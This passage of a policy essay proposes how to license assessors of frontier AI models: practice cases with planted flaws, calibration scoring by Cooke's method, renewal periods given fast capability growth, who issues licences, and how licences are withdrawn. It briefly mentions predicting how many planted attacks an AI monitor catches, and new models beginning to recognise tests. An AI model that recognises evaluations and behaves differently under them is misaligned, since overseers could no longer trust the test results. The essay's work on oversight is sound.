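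Assessors must be able to judge whether a reply resolves the flaw they found. On the Cambrian line, the assessor asked for the missing document but accepted something else. A second stage could test this skill. After the candidate reports, someone playing the developer replies to each finding, with an imaginary release a few hours away. Some replies solve the problem, and others are detailed, polite answers to a different question. The examiners count how many findings the candidate wrongly closes and how many they keep open after a proper answer.

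Candidates would know they were being tested, so they might be braver than they would be with a real client. Assessors have the same difficulty with AI models. The test would still catch people who cannot tell a good reply from an irrelevant one, but it would be less useful for catching those who can tell and give in anyway.

Candidates should be able to use AI in the test if they would use it at work. AI makes some planted flaws too easy to find, so examiners should first run a strong model on each case to see what it finds. Some evidence suggests people would still have plenty to do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are closer to an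 assessor's work than coding is, but models may improve at them too, so examiners would have to keep checking.

### Questions with known answers

Assessors also need to know how confident to be in their judgments. Roger Cooke's method for weighting experts can test this, and *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) explains how the scoring works.

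For each question, the expert usually gives three numbers, which divide the possible answers into four bands. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth will fall below the lowest number about 5% of the time, between the lowest and the middle 45%, between the middle and the highest 45%, and above the highest 5%. About one true answer in ten will therefore fall outside the expert's range.

The organiser measures how far the results differ from this pattern:

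T = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

N is the number of questions, s is the share of answers that fell in a band, and p is the share that should have. The organiser adds up the values for the four bands to get T. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. A separate information score is higher for narrower ranges, and the expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores.

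Suppose three assessors each answer 20 questions with a range, such as how many planted attacks a particular monitor will catch. Dee's ranges cover half the scale, Eli's a fifth, and Fay's five-sixths. To keep the arithmetic simple, every range is centered on the scale's midpoint, and half the correct answers fall on each side of it.

| Assessor | Answers outside the range (about 2 expected) | Calibration | Information | Weight |
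|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dee | 4 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 95% |
| Eli | 8 | 0.006 | 1.15 | 3% |
| Fay | 0 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 2% |

Dee's bands contain 2, 8, 8 and 2 answers, so T is 40 × (0.2 ln 2 + 0.8 ln 0.89), or about 1.8. A well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly 62% of the time, so Dee's four misses are not a concern. Eli misses eight, which a well-calibrated expert would do less than once in a hundred tests. A client might well have preferred Eli, who sounds the most precise. Fay's ranges always contain the answer but are so wide that they give almost no information.

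There is some evidence that these scores reflect expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which Cooke and Goossens compared teachers at a technical training institution with its students. On technical questions, the teachers did significantly better on both scores. According to the same paper, studies that compare Cooke's weights with simple averages are less convincing, because they evaluated the methods using Cooke's own scores and the same questions that had set the weights, which may have favoured Cooke's method.

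A licence also needs a pass mark, whereas Cooke's method mainly compares the members of a panel. If the pass mark for calibration were 0.05, about one well-calibrated candidate in 20 would fail by chance. Far more could fail if the questions were related. For example, if all 20 questions were about one new model that turned out to be surprisingly good, even sensible candidates would miss many answers in the same direction. In Calleo's simulations of related questions, up to 68% of well-calibrated experts failed at this pass mark under the usual score.

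Adding more questions does not necessarily solve this. Calleo calculates that if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can provide as much information as about 15 independent questions. An examiner should therefore ask about different developers, monitors and kinds of test. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites advice that the method probably needs more than ten questions to work well, though each extra question takes up the experts' time.

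A licensing scheme would best use the calibration test to identify people like Eli and make them practise before retaking it. The scheme should not use the test to rank good assessors, or treat the result as proof that someone can judge the chance of a catastrophe.

### Five years on the railway, 3.6 months in AI

A signalling engineer's licence needs a check after five years. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of task AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. If that rate continued for five years, the tasks would become about 100,000 times longer.

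The estimate is about how well models do largely software tasks, so it does not imply that an assessor's knowledge loses nine-tenths of its value every year. Confidence intervals and safety arguments work the same way whether a model can work for an hour or a month. An assessor who learned to use them in 2026 should still be able to use them in 2031.

The trend is also a better guide to the direction of progress than to what a model can do at work. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the estimates of how long people take could make the task lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important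 Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the chart overstates what models can do in real work by much more than this. By Naam's calculation, projections from METR's chart were 33 times longer than the tasks OpenAI's models could complete inside the company with 80% success.

Any conclusion based on a model's limits, such as METR's view of Anthropic's July models, may soon be out of date. An assessor who last studied capability tests a year ago might not know that new models pass all of them or have begun to recognise a certain kind of test. The pace of progress can also change. METR's first dataset, from March 2025, showed task length doubling about every seven months, or slightly more than tripling each year.

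Different parts of the licence should therefore last for different periods. The parts covering statistics and the structure of arguments could probably last five years. Category licences could require a new practice case based on recent evidence every year. The licensing body could send holders a short compulsory update whenever a major finding changes how they should interpret a test result.

The argument against annual checks is that good assessors are busy and may leave if renewal takes too long, as Hackitt's panel fears in building inspection. A full examination every year would be too much, but a one-day practice case would be bearable, especially if it replaced some of the courses that professional bodies usually require.

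### The first assessors

A licensing scheme would need a way to choose its first licence holders. The fastest is to accept people with impressive careers, perhaps using the EU's examples of qualified evaluators, but they would then become the examiners without anyone having tested their judgement. Experienced assessors from railways and nuclear power could choose the first licence holders instead. They know how weak safety arguments fail, but most would not recognise a badly designed alignment test.

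Having the founders test each other would be better. Staff at METR could write a practice case for staff at the AI Security Institute, and vice versa, with a statistician and an assessor from an older industry checking the marks. The first licences should expire after about two years, and to renew them, founders would have to pass a case written by people who joined later. This would prevent founders from keeping a licence just because they were there first, though it would not remove blind spots that the whole field shares.

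The scheme's founders would come from a small pool. Most of the UK's 12,500 AI assurance workers do work other than frontier assessment, and neither the government institutes nor the independent evaluators appear to publish how many of their people could lead one. The institutes' budgets suggest a wide gap between countries. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the American government's centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which implies roughly $80 million for the British one.

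In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, an independent evaluator, office space, equipment and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Six companies had signed a White House safety accord the month before. Giving each company an outside team of this size would take 36 people, or 72 if a second team repeated every assessment, plus specialists in biological weapons and security. Some evaluators already work on more than one project. Jurkovic and Barnes, who wrote METR's October review with one other person, were also among the eleven contributors to its November report on capabilities.

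Many potential assessors have ties to developers. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally, which is a sensible condition for any licence. Friendship is harder to guard against. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. The company compares the arrangement to resident inspectors at large banks. Assessors learn much more this way than from a report, but after a year of working alongside a developer's staff, they may find it awkward to write that the staff's work is inadequate. The scheme could limit how long anyone stays with one developer, though in such a small field each move would lose a lot of knowledge.

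### Who should issue the licence

Developers should not license assessors, because they would be choosing who assesses them. A government institute has the expertise and can keep secrets, but it may not stay independent. ABC News reports that the American government's AI centre has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and now informally reports to a White House office. Some critics worry that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. A licence from such a body might also lose its value after an election.

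A professional body such as BCS would be steadier, but it has little experience of frontier models and, like the engineering institutions, would depend on members' fees. An independent non-profit body with government-approved standards, like the one Brundage and colleagues propose for audit firms, could pay for scarce experts. The AI Security Institute could then help write practice cases without deciding who passes. The independent body looks like the best option, although it would take the longest to set up.

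The body would also have to work across borders. California plans a register, Illinois requires audits, the EU has its own examples of qualifications, and Britain is writing a skills framework. If each required a separate examination, a few dozen experts would spend much of the year taking them. Planted flaws don't vary by jurisdiction, so governments could share the technical tests and add a short local one on the law.

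A government may refuse to let a foreign assessor see evidence about weapons, whatever licence they hold. The scheme should keep security clearance separate from licensing, so that a refusal is not treated as a judgement of the assessor's competence. Recognition of foreign licences would be hardest in China, which builds many frontier systems but has less independent assessment, according to Brundage and colleagues. Chinese developers would be unlikely to admit assessors licensed by a body that answered only to Western governments.

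### What would make developers use it

Few people took up the Texas software licence because almost nobody needed it. A law requiring developers to use licensed assessors would be the strongest way to create demand, because a reluctant developer could not ignore it. But passing it before enough assessors had qualified would repeat the problem England had with its building inspectors. A voluntary scheme would have to start soon to be useful for the first Illinois audits.

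Developers could commit themselves earlier. The White House accord, signed on 29 September 2026, includes internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as voluntary but "morally binding", with room for federal legislation later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "police yourselves". The administration has not said how it will check that the companies comply.

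Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but the question is good. The signatories could answer part of it by agreeing to use only licensed leads once there are enough, though they could drop that promise if it became inconvenient.

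Customers can make a promise harder to drop by making it a condition of purchase. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits by accredited auditors before buying AI for high-stakes work such as health and defence. Network Rail made signalling licences matter in much the same way. A government requirement would affect any developer that wants government contracts, but some developers don't sell to governments, and at least one has hardly any customers.

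Insurers could also require an assessment by a licensed assessor before covering a company that uses a frontier model. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies, and a trusted assessment might persuade them to cover it. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work better for ordinary business use than for the development of frontier models, where the risks are too uncertain to price. Insurance would therefore help least with the catastrophic risks that are the main reason to license these assessors.

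Procurement looks like the most promising of these options to start with. A government can require a licence in its contracts without passing a new law, and can relax the requirement if there are too few assessors. Legislation could follow once the tests have run for a few years and people know whether they work.

### Complaints and withdrawal

A licence that nobody can lose would have little effect on how assessors behave. But when the evidence is secret, the public will find it difficult to complain about an assessor because they cannot see what the assessor ignored. The developer can see the evidence, but it is unlikely to complain about an assessor who was too lenient and more likely to complain about a strict one.

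The licensing body should therefore look for problems itself. It could have another team repeat a few assessments a year, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for audits. It should also take confidential complaints from junior assessors and from the developer's staff, who are most likely to know that someone signed a report without reading the evidence.

A licensing body should withdraw a licence when an assessor hides a conflict of interest, signs work outside their category, or endorses evidence they have not read. It should not withdraw one just because an assessor turned out to be wrong. Good assessors will sometimes be wrong about frontier models, and if one error could end a career, they would refuse to assess the most dangerous systems or object to everything. An assessor who repeatedly misses ordinary flaws could lose the licence until they pass the practice cases again.

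Assessors would also need protection from developers. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor might fear a lawsuit from a company whose share price fell after a critical report. They propose limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice, but do not want this to leave neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm.

The licence could also require assessors to tell readers when a developer has removed evidence that matters to the conclusion. METR already has the right to do this at Anthropic, which cannot veto METR's reports but can redact information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. If every licensed assessor had a duty to disclose such removals, a developer could not avoid disclosure by hiring a different one.
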